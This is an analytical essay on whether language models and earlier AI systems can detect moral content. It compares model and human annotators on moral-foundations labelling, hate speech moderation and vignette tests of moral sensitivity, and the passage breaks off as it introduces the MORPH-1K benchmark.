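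People tend to favour the same patterns when they learn from examples. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, follows Wittgenstein in attributing this to shared biology and upbringing, which machines lack. Graff imagines a robot looking after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. From examples, the robot learns to step in whenever he tries to buy ordinary bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, it steps in when he tries to buy that too, because it learned to recognise things that look like bread. A human carer would have understood that the point was to protect his health.

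Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have a related worry about categories whose boundaries depend on what people value. A learner looking for a simple description of the world might find a category such as blue without knowing what people value. But a surgeon's incision and a mugger's knife wound can be physically similar, and we put them in different categories because we care about consent and health. The boundary seems simple to us because we apply these values without noticing. A machine that looks for the simplest description fitting its examples may draw it somewhere else.

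A machine is most likely to learn the wrong category when something morally important never varies in its training data. If every tattoo in the data was voluntary, the machine can't learn from the labels whether consent matters to tattooing. More varied examples would help, and so would text about consent in other settings, which language models see plenty of in training. But no training set covers everything, so we should expect a machine and a person who agree on ordinary cases to disagree on unusual ones.

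### Moral sensitivity and practical wisdom

Graff mainly argues that machines lack moral sensitivity, which Graff describes as a practical skill. Graff draws on McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum, all of whom owe something to Aristotle. On their view, people acquire the skill through guided practice, the way they learn to play jazz, and use it much as they recognise a familiar face. They can't learn it from rules, because some of what matters is unique to the situation. Nussbaum gives the example of a good friend, who responds to a particular person and the history the two of them share.

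This argument works well against systems that follow rules written in advance. Graff asks whether the healthcare robot should tell a patient's family that he has refused his medicine. The answer depends partly on whether the family is overbearing, and a family can be overbearing in more ways than anyone could list, such as in its tone of voice or how often it visits.

Graff makes a different and more modest case against trained systems. Graff grants that such a system could in principle do the right thing as well as good human moral agents, or better, but argues that we couldn't reliably predict that it would. We can listen to a person's reasons and see how she takes correction, but Graff thinks we have only statistics about a neural network, and good statistics can mislead us. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that very accurate image classifiers could give a completely different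 answer after changes to the picture that made no meaningful difference to a human viewer.

This is a reason to be cautious about relying on such a system, but it doesn't show how well the system detects anything. Part of it is also out of date. Graff writes that we can't ask a neural network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view, or get confirmation that it has understood a correction. People now do both with language models all the time. A model's explanation is weaker evidence than a person's, because a system trained on human writing might produce a good explanation without having the skill. But we can also check whether its answers to new cases improve after the correction, which is a large part of how we judge whether a person has understood.

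Graff's point about training data is stronger. A real situation includes sights, sounds and memories that the people involved share, and all of that is very hard to put into a training example. Social life also changes, for instance when people start flying drones for fun. People usually have some sense of when a new technology raises a moral issue, but a model trained on older cases may not.

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons assume, for the sake of argument, that a machine could be as moral as a nice teenager, with good habits learned from examples. They deny that it could have practical wisdom, or *phronesis* in Aristotle's term, which enables a mature person to work out what to do when habits and principles don't settle it. In one of their examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then gets the chance to fulfil a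 lifelong wish to see the band Primus, which would mean staying away overnight. Some people would forgive him for breaking his promise. Groff and Symons think that a machine could only rank the promise against the concert arbitrarily. It might learn each value from its own set of examples, but it would then need another set to learn which value comes first, and perhaps another to govern that choice.

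It isn't clear why the machine would need separate sets. It could learn from people's overall judgments in cases where values conflict, which is roughly how a teenager becomes wiser. Groff and Symons would reply that *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, by its nature involves more than generalising from past cases. Their conclusion then depends on whether people have this further ability, and a sceptic could say that wise people are just unusually good at generalising from long experience.

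The dispute matters little for detection. A nice teenager could notice that the man would be breaking a promise and that his colleague might be upset. It would also be strange to require practical wisdom for matching the average person, since according to Groff and Symons, Aristotle thought that young people, and even busy or distracted adults, were not capable of it.

### Guarini's network

Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Guarini tested the idea. One early network, which Graff mentions, learned from the moral intuitions of 60 college students and applied them to new examples with some accuracy. A later one, the Moral Case Classifier, has 24 units between its input and output, which is tiny by current standards.

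Guarini's network received each case one phrase at a time. The phrases said who acted (Jack or Jill), whether that person killed the other or allowed the other to die, and what the motives or consequences were, chosen from lists of six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible, then tested it on 267 others. In 37 cases, 4 in the training set and 33 in the test set, one person killed the other to escape a burden that someone had imposed. The network classified all of these as impermissible. Another 37 cases, divided the same way between the two sets, were identical except that the person allowed the other to die, and the network classified all of them as permissible.

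The network had therefore learned a distinction from a handful of examples without anyone giving it a rule. Guarini then examined how it represented the cases internally. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side. The network classified killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, but on one statistical measure of distance, its internal representation of such killing was closer to those of the permissible cases.

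Guarini concluded that each feature pushed in its own direction, and that the final step gave killing more weight than the internal representation did. He calls such regularities contributory standards, meaning that a feature always counts the same way but its weight can vary. This is awkward for particularists who had hoped neural networks would support their view, because the network seems to have learned something like rough principles.

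The experiment was still a long way from moral perception. Guarini supplied the morally relevant phrases, and the test cases recombined them, so the network never had to find such features in ordinary text.

### Moral foundations inside language models

Modern language models do start from ordinary text. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five moral foundations inside 14 of these models, which ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models came in seven pairs. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

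Yu and colleagues used about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, most of them written by another language model and checked by people. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. For care, for example, they averaged the activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of mere convention, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral content, ran them through the model without the labels, and scored each post by how far its activations lay along that direction.

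In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, the posts with moral labels scored differently from a baseline of social conventions, with gaps of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen labelled post would outscore a randomly chosen baseline item about 55% of the time at the smallest gap and 69% at the largest (chance is 50%). These figures are modest, and they come from the layer of each model that separated the scores best. But a single direction is a crude measure, and a model may well detect care or loyalty in ways that one direction doesn't capture.

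The base models already had this structure, so it came from learning to predict text rather than from later training in good behaviour. Further training changed it unevenly. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the gap for care grew by 0.35, while in Qwen2.5-7B the gaps for all five foundations shrank.

Yu and colleagues also found that the directions influence the values a model expresses. They added each direction to a model's activations, in varying amounts, while it answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. The researchers did not test whether adding a direction also changes how well a model recognises care or loyalty in a post.

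At a finer scale, they found that care in one Llama model divided into several narrower features, some responding to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. A category with several distinct parts is what one would expect from Jackson, Pettit and Smith's "F1 or F2 or F3", and it is more like jade than a single mineral. This doesn't refute shapelessness, however, because Reddit users who write about morality often use moral words, and the models may have been responding partly to those words rather than to the events the posts describe.

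## How do language models compare with people at detecting moral content in text?

People who label texts for moral content often disagree. One measure of their agreement is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a tweet expresses care, PABAK is twice the proportion of texts on which two annotators agree, minus one. Annotators who agree on 80% of tweets score 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Perfect agreement scores 1, and two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time and score 0.

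In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska give these scores for three collections of English texts in which annotators had looked for the five moral foundations:

| Collection | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News passages | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Tweets | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

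The lowest score, 0.33 for care in news passages, means that two annotators gave the same answer about 67% of the time. The highest, 0.83 for sanctity on Reddit, means they did so about 92% of the time. Training may explain part of the difference. Twenty-three trained annotators labelled the tweets and six labelled the Reddit comments, while 654 crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, labelled the news.

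The high scores are less impressive than they look, because PABAK always assumes that chance would produce 50% agreement. The two people in the earlier example who flagged photographs at random agreed on 82% of them, which would give a PABAK of 0.64, the same as the score for fairness on Reddit. Cohen's kappa instead estimates chance agreement from how often each person says yes, so it would be 0 for this pair. If few Reddit comments express sanctity, annotators could reach 92% agreement mainly by leaving the same comments unmarked.

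Agreement was lower on the broader question of whether a text had any moral content. The scores were 0.34 for tweets and 0.38 for Reddit, so two annotators disagreed about nearly a third of the texts. The argument from agreement depends on much more agreement than this. But some of the disagreement may come from the labels, since two people can both see that a tweet is about a suffering child and still disagree about whether it "expresses" care.

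### Inferring labels from disagreement

A majority vote gives an unreliable annotator as much weight as a reliable one. Skorski and Landowska instead used a version of the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rates. For the moral category of care, it estimates how often an annotator applies the label to texts that express care and how often they apply it to texts that don't.

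The tables and the true labels depend on each other, so the method estimates them together. A simple version starts with majority votes as provisional labels and estimates each annotator's table by comparing her answers with them. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. Skorski and Landowska's program searched for the best-fitting tables directly, but the idea is the same.

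Suppose a fifth of all texts express care. Ana finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Ben and Carl each find 50% and wrongly flag 10%. Ana flags a particular text, and Ben and Carl don't. To compare the two possibilities, we multiply how common each one is by the probability of each person's answer:

- care is present: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045
- care is absent: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.032

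The probability that the text expresses care is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.032), or about 58%, although a majority vote would have labeled it as not expressing care.

The method must start by assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with every label reversed. It also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Carl both miss texts that express care sarcastically, the method treats their answers as two pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

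### People and models on the same texts

The main comparison in *Beyond Human Judgment* tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since overtaken. The three collections contain over 100,000 texts, with over 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people. Each model read one text at a time and answered true or false for each moral foundation. The prompt described the model as an expert in moral psychology and included no examples. Skorski and Landowska then added the model to the data as another annotator, fitted the error tables, and ranked it among the human annotators by balanced accuracy.

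The models typically ranked in the top quarter. On average, their false negative rate, the share of texts belonging to a category that they missed, was 19.4%, compared with 52.7% for people. Their average false positive rate was 16.1%, compared with 10.1% for people. These rates give a balanced accuracy of about 82% for the models and 69% for people.

The models may have missed fewer cases partly because they flagged texts more readily, but a rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain the whole difference. The calculation assumes that a reader flags a text when the strength of her impression that it belongs to the category passes a threshold, and that these strengths follow two bell curves of equal width, one for texts that belong and one for texts that don't. If a person with the average human error rates lowered her threshold until her false positive rate matched the models' 16.1%,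 she would find about 59% of the texts that belong, compared with the models' 81%.

One exception was GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that Skorski and Landowska tested only on the news passages. It ranked between the 45th and 49th percentiles for loyalty, authority and sanctity, but did better on care and fairness. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were also exceptions on Reddit, where each ranked at the 14th percentile for "any moral content", which is last out of seven because only six people had labelled that collection. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked in the middle on the same question, and on tweets all three models ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles.

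A likely reason is that false positives add up across the five moral foundations. A model has five chances to wrongly flag a comment with no moral content. Llama 4 Maverick's false positive rates on Reddit ranged from about 11% for sanctity to 29% for fairness. If these errors were independent, it would flag at least one foundation in 66% of comments that had none, compared with 26% for the average human coder. Both figures are probably too high, because false positives tend to occur in the same comments. But they show how a model can be good at detecting each foundation and still be poor at telling whether a comment has any moral content.

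### How far to trust the reference labels

Skorski and Landowska inferred the reference labels from the same annotators they were scoring. They added each model as an extra annotator, so its answers helped determine what counted as correct. This matters most for the news collection, which has only about 1.3 human annotations per passage, so the model's answer was one of two for most passages. A labeller that answers consistently across passages can pull the inferred labels towards its own answers.

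People scored worst on news, with balanced accuracies of 62% to 64%, and the models had some of their highest rankings there. The tweets and Reddit comments are better evidence because they have between three and four human annotations each. The models still outranked most annotators on nearly every foundation in those texts. The exception was fairness on Reddit, where DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were at the 43rd percentile. But we can't use even these labels to detect a mistake that most annotators shared.

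Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to check some posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had. The expert agreed with the model in most cases. This shows that annotators do miss moral content, but we can't use it to estimate how often, because the posts were selected for this kind of disagreement. The check also wouldn't find moral content that the model had missed.

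One published example is a post about a therapist who should have known "not to tell her anything". No annotator marked any moral foundation, which was clearly a miss, since the writer calls the behaviour immoral. But Claude Sonnet 4 marked all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the post treated confidentiality as sacred. The writer mentions neither purity nor disgust, so many readers would call the sanctity label a false positive.

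Some of the human annotators' misses may also have come from following instructions. The guidelines for the tweet collection warned them against "unfounded speculation about authorial intent". An annotator who left a doubtful tweet unmarked may have detected the same hint of moral feeling as the model but judged it too weak to count.

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence, independent of any model's answers, that human annotators can agree well and still miss many of the same cases. Two annotators with a background in linguistics decided whether German passages containing words such as "freedom" or "guilt" moralised, meaning that they used a moral value to support a demand or position. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. But when three experts re-examined the test passages that had been labelled neutral, they found another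 278 that moralised. Mainly because of this extra checking, 45% of the test passages were counted as moralising, compared with 18% of the passages outside the test set.

Becker and colleagues also show why moral vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a text moralises. One of their passages moralises by attacking a mayor who promotes prestige projects but says nothing about child poverty. Another mentions child poverty only to describe how researchers collected data about it. Most of the passages, like the second, used moral words without making a moral demand.

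These studies measure something narrower than how well models detect morally relevant categories. *Beyond Human Judgment* prompts models to judge whether moral values "are expressed in the text", not whether anything in the situation matters morally. A doctor's note that a child has three broken ribs expresses no value, but the injury matters morally. A football fan who calls a striker's transfer a betrayal expresses loyalty, though perhaps nobody has betrayed anyone. High scores show that models recognise what writers moralise about, but cases where nobody points out the morally relevant feature need different tests.

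### When the category is rare

Error rates can give a misleading impression of how far to trust an individual flag. Suppose 5% of texts belong to a category, and apply the average error rates from *Beyond Human Judgment* to 10,000 texts:

| Labeller | Found (of 500) | False negatives | False positives (of 9,500) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 403 | 97 | 1,530 | 21% |
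| Average person | 237 | 263 | 960 | 20% |

Only about one flag in five is correct, whether the model or the person raised it. Even a fairly low error rate produces many false alarms across the 9,500 texts outside the category. The model's false positive rate would have to fall from 16.1% to about 4% for half of its flags to be correct.

The flags are still useful. A text the model flags is about four times as likely to belong to the category as a text picked at random, and someone who reads only the flagged texts reads 1,933 instead of 10,000. The model finds 166 more of the relevant texts than the person does, but it also raises 570 more false alarms.

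How closely models match people depends partly on which people they are compared with. The human average includes the crowdworkers who labelled the news, whose false positive rates were about 15%. The trained coders who labelled Reddit comments had an average rate of about 6%. If 5% of the Reddit comments belonged to a category, about 31% of the comments these coders flagged would belong to it, compared with 21% of those Claude Sonnet 4 flagged. But Claude Sonnet 4 would find about 90% of the comments in the category, while the coders would find about 50%.

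### Delphi and the average opinion

In an earlier project, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington introduced a model called Delphi in 2021 and let the public ask it questions online. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, reports that they trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

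Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new examples from the same collection. It reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples. GPT-4 scored 79.5%, but it received no examples, whereas Delphi had trained on this kind of question. Examples can make a large difference, since they raised the older GPT-3's score from 60.2% to 82.8%. To tell whether Delphi met the average-human standard, we would also need to know how often a single crowdworker's answers match the labels.

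Most of Delphi's answers were verdicts, such as "it's wrong", which combine detecting what matters with deciding how much it matters, but some of its errors are still informative. Jiang and colleagues tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, but with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2% overall. Delphi may therefore have made some of the original errors by reading a moral claim as a description of how people are currently treated. It also accepted eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

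Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to teaching models to make ethical judgments from text, arguing that average opinion is no substitute for ethics. They gave the example of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, but anyone can check an ox's weight. Moral answers can't be checked this way, and a majority can be badly wrong. They mention prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. Societies correct such views through argument and dissent, which a model that returns the average answer cannot replace.

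This is a strong objection to treating Delphi as a moral authority, and Jiang and colleagues agree that it isn't ready to guide people's decisions. It is weaker against a claim about detection alone. Judging whether a message threatens to burn down someone's house is more like judging the weight of the ox, because there is usually a right answer. People who disagree about how to punish the sender can still agree on whether the message is a threat.

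The objection still has some force, however. People decide what thick concepts such as "demeaning" cover partly through the kind of debate that Talat and colleagues describe. If most annotators share a prejudice against Roma people, they may not notice that a joke about Roma people is demeaning. A model trained on their labels would probably make the same mistake.

Talat and colleagues made two other criticisms that apply directly to detection. They argue that short texts are a poor stand-in for real situations, citing an experiment in which people chose differently when they read a moral dilemma than when they acted it out in virtual reality. They also argue that Delphi's training data mixed moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. A model could match such labels without learning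 to tell a moral failing from a health risk.

### Hate speech and abuse

Content moderation is the largest practical test of moral detection, because online platforms must decide every day which posts attack or threaten people. Models do best when the abuse is explicit. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research survey, reports that large models can agree closely with human moderators about explicit toxicity. The models are often more consistent than crowdworkers, though not always more accurate.

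Detecting hate speech is harder on real social media, partly because it is rare there. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets, drawn from everything posted publicly on Twitter in one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that frequency, only about one in 70 flags would be correct for a model with the average error rates from the moral foundations study.

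Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without giving it any labelled tweets as examples. It flagged a large share of the hateful tweets, but also so many others that very few of its flags were correct. This may have been partly because the prompt counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators followed Twitter's own policy, which covered direct attacks on protected groups and the promotion of violence against them. A model could therefore have followed the prompt perfectly and still disagreed with the annotators' labels.

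The specialised classifiers in the study had the same trouble with yes-or-no decisions, but they were good at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Within that group, about one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using models to choose what human moderators review first and leaving the final decision to people.

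The human labels were uncertain too. Agreement among the three annotators on whether a tweet was hateful, merely offensive or neither was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. In one part of the data, 423 tweets were labelled hateful by at least one annotator, but only 103 by all three. The reference label was the majority view, and the lead author then reviewed every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. Matching these reviewed labels is a more demanding standard than matching one typical person's, so GPT-5.1's poor precision does not show that it did worse than an average person would.

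*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that most hate speech detectors did much worse on posts by people than on text from language models. A benchmark full of machine-written examples would therefore overestimate how well these detectors work on a real platform.

#### Insults, quotation and irony

Tonneau and colleagues found that the most common false positives among the tweets that hate speech classifiers scored highest were offensive but did not attack a protected group. On average, these made up 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Many other tweets quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. For example, a woman reporting abuse might repeat what a stranger shouted at her on a bus, and a system that reacts mainly to the words may flag her tweet.

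Results on *HateCheck*, a set of test posts that each target a particular weakness, show how severe this problem was in some older open models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified 94% of posts that quote hate in order to condemn it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have produced fewer errors than any of the three models. Llama-3 was much better at catching hate disguised by spaces between letters, with an error rate of only 8%.

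Models are also likely to miss hate expressed through irony or innuendo, because a post can be hateful without containing a hateful word. Among *HateCheck* posts that insulted a group only by implication, Mistral misjudged 42% and Flan-T5 29%. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) also found that moderation models had difficulty with subtle hate speech and implicit bias. People miss irony too, especially in short posts from strangers, so a fair comparison would show people the same posts without any surrounding conversation.

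#### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Some errors affect particular groups more than others. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes earlier classifiers that labelled tweets in African American English as offensive too often compared with tweets in standard American English. Researchers tried to correct this bias in one such model, BERT, by changing the weight given to each training example. A classifier can learn this bias if words or spellings typical of a dialect are overrepresented in the posts that annotators marked as offensive.

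Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify because members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group to show pride or friendship. Whether the word is an attack can therefore depend on who uses it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

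The systems agreed very little with the majority of these annotators (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). For the n-word, nearly every score was negative, meaning agreement was worse than chance. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system were more accurate, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

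Some of the low scores are more informative than others. WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI designed mainly to check conversations between people and language models, flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request. It could not answer "reclaimed", so Chance and Chang had to treat each flag as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. The general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, did answer the question, but they were fairly old.

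Definitions helped some models and hurt others. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most after the researchers told it that reclaimed language did not break the rules, but it did not get much better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory language. It gave lower hate scores to both kinds of post. This raised its overall score because it had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, but it also made the model more likely to miss real attacks.

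A study at the University of Queensland (2026) found a similar pattern with political opinions. The researchers gave language models 400 personas with fairly extreme political views and asked them to identify hateful content. The kinds of errors the models made shifted in line with the personas' politics, but their overall accuracy did not change. Two moderators, human or machine, can therefore be equally accurate and still treat the same person's posts very differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven leading systems and found that they often gave different verdicts on identical content, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

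The slur experiment also held the models to a higher standard than the average person's judgment. Someone outside a community may not know how its members use a slur, and could easily have done as badly as the models. The annotators also had an advantage because they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. Without that information, a single sentence may not contain enough evidence to decide.

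## Do models notice what matters when nobody points it out?

Asking a model whether a tweet is hateful tells it what to look for. People often have to notice what matters without being prompted, as when a carer comes to make an old woman's breakfast and has to notice that the woman is much thinner than she was last month. This takes moral sensitivity, which is harder to test than detection because almost any test reveals part of the answer.

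### How a written case helps the reader

Most tests of moral judgment use vignettes, which are short written stories. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, list five ways in which the authors of vignettes signal what matters:

- They include only details with obvious moral importance.
- They use loaded words, such as "steal", "lie" or "save".
- They present the story as a dilemma, which usually ends in a choice.
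- They leave out details that might catch the eye but don't matter morally, such as the weather.
- They benefit from readers' assumption that a writer mentions things for a reason.

This invented vignette has all of these cues:

> Dana, a home carer, discovers that her colleague Rob is stealing from a vulnerable client with dementia. Should she report him, or stay loyal to a friend?

Without most of them, it might read:

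> Dana and Rob got to Mrs Okafor's flat at eight. It was raining, and the radio was on. Mrs Okafor asked Dana what day it was, and asked again while Dana was making toast. Rob took two £20 notes from the purse on the hall table, put them in his coat and went to change the bed. The kettle was new. Dana wrote up the visit, and they drove to their next client.

A reader of the short version could list theft, vulnerability and loyalty by copying its words. A reader of the long version has to pick out the banknotes from among details like the rain and the kettle, and connect them with a woman who can't keep track of the day. Removing loaded words can also remove information, and the long version leaves open the innocent explanation that Mrs Okafor asked Rob to do her shopping.

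The wording of the question matters as much as the story, because asking "What is morally relevant here?" reveals that something is. The main experiments on moral sensitivity have models list the relevant features of a case or give a verdict on it. A stricter test would have a model write up Dana's visit and check whether its notes mention the money.

### Six models, lay people and philosophers

In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 published vignettes, including the well-known case of Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the drug that might save her. Six language models and 22 lay people named up to five features that the character should consider. They also weighted the features, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each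 of these five tasks.

The researchers turned the choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a method closely related to chess ratings. The lay answers have a score of 0, and an answer with score s beats a lay answer with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means its answer would beat a lay answer about 58% of the time.

The second experiment started with unpublished stories. GPT-4o rewrote 30 of them to remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant features with irrelevant detail, and an expert in moral philosophy picked the best 12. In one, which never uses the word "neglect", Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The day is warm, a train passes, and Ethan is slim and tall. Boxes cover the floor, and the three children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them and try to hug him. Ethan describes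 what he has seen to his boss, who tells him not to mention it to anyone else.

The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into the share of comparisons each system would win against the lay answers.

| Answers from | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
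| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Professional philosophers | not included | no significant difference |

Four of the six models beat the lay answers on the published vignettes, but three did worse than the lay answers on the new ones, where Claude scored lowest at −0.35. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features in the new vignettes, but no model differed significantly from the lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This fits the idea that models reason well about the features they find but sometimes fail to find them.

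The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five points. Training in ethics may not help people notice what matters in everyday situations, or the judges, who were also lay people, may not have recognised or valued whatever the philosophers did better.

#### What the comparison leaves open

The lay answers were better than average because, in the first experiment, the researchers collected four to six for each vignette and kept the best. They recruited people in the same way for the second experiment. For each model, they used the first answer. If judges could rank answers perfectly, a model as good as a typical lay person would beat the best of five lay answers only one time in six. Real judges are inconsistent, which would bring that figure closer to half. On a typical comparison, about 73% of judges agreed with the majority, compared with the 62% expected if groups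 of about ten chose at random. A model that wins 41% of comparisons with hand-picked answers could therefore still meet the average-human standard.

Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that the judges may have reacted to style. Language models write fluently and at length, and a judge might reward or penalize that without considering which features the answer names.

Neither problem easily explains why models did worse on the new vignettes, because both experiments had both problems. But several things changed between the experiments, and the results can't show which change mattered. The new vignettes had more clutter and fewer loaded words, and no model could have seen them in training. Different people wrote the lay answers, and most of the judges lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second.

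They also can't show what kind of mistake the models made. A list of five features can lose because it leaves out the thin children (a false negative) or because it includes the passing train (a false positive).

Even the new vignettes kept some cues. Eleven of the 12 end by asking what the character should do, and several offer two options, such as whether a grandson should follow his grandmother's request or keep her on life support. The experiment gives good reason to distrust high scores on familiar vignettes, but with only 12 cases, all about personal dilemmas, it is weaker evidence that models are less morally sensitive than people.

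### Irrelevant stories that change a verdict

A morally sensitive reader should also be able to ignore what doesn't matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 distractors, half of them short texts and half pictures, split evenly among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One text describes a picnic under a linden tree, and another a foul-smelling drunk who grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The set excludes anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because such an event might excuse someone from their usual duties.

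They placed these distractors before moral questions and measured how the probability of each possible answer changed. In one test, they asked models whether each of 500 everyday situations was good, acceptable or wrong. The situations came from Norm Bank, the collection of moral judgments used to train Delphi. The table gives the average probability of the answer "wrong".

| Model | No distractor | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
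|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% | 34% | 47% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 48% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 35% | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |

After an unpleasant text, Gemma judged almost everything to be wrong. Its probability of giving that verdict moved by 48 percentage points on average, the largest shift in the study. Gemma, Llama and Qwen are small models, with three or four billion parameters, but the larger GPT-4.1 also shifted, by 35 points in the same condition.

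Models' choices were often more stable when the right answer was obvious. Shaw and colleagues also used 687 clear-cut choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant texts lowered GPT-4.1's average probability of choosing the moral option only from 100% to 98.6%. Llama's fell from 96% to 66%, but it also fell to 75% after a neutral text, so most of the drop came from adding a story, whether or not it was unpleasant.

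Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, nor did letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering. In one case, it reasoned that an unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. Qwen treated the distractor as a clue to what a person would do, which is partly a misunderstanding of the task. The question was "Which of the following would you do?", and people in bad moods sometimes behave worse.

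A model can change its verdict without having missed anything. Shaw and colleagues also gave the models 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Distractors moved the probabilities of verdicts by up to 28 points, but the moral values that the models mentioned in their explanations did not differ significantly from one distractor to another. The models may have noticed the same considerations each time and weighed them differently.

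It is also unclear whether people would do any better. Shaw and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pleasant smells in a shopping centre made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though critics have questioned whether such experiments are valid. The study shows that some models are unstable, but no people answered the moral questions with the 60 distractors, so we can't tell whether those models are less stable than the average person.

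### The same case with and without clutter

A year after *Discerning What Matters*, several of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 vignettes written by GPT-5.4. The vignettes cover the five moral foundations, individually and in pairs, in settings ranging from family life to the treatment of outsiders.

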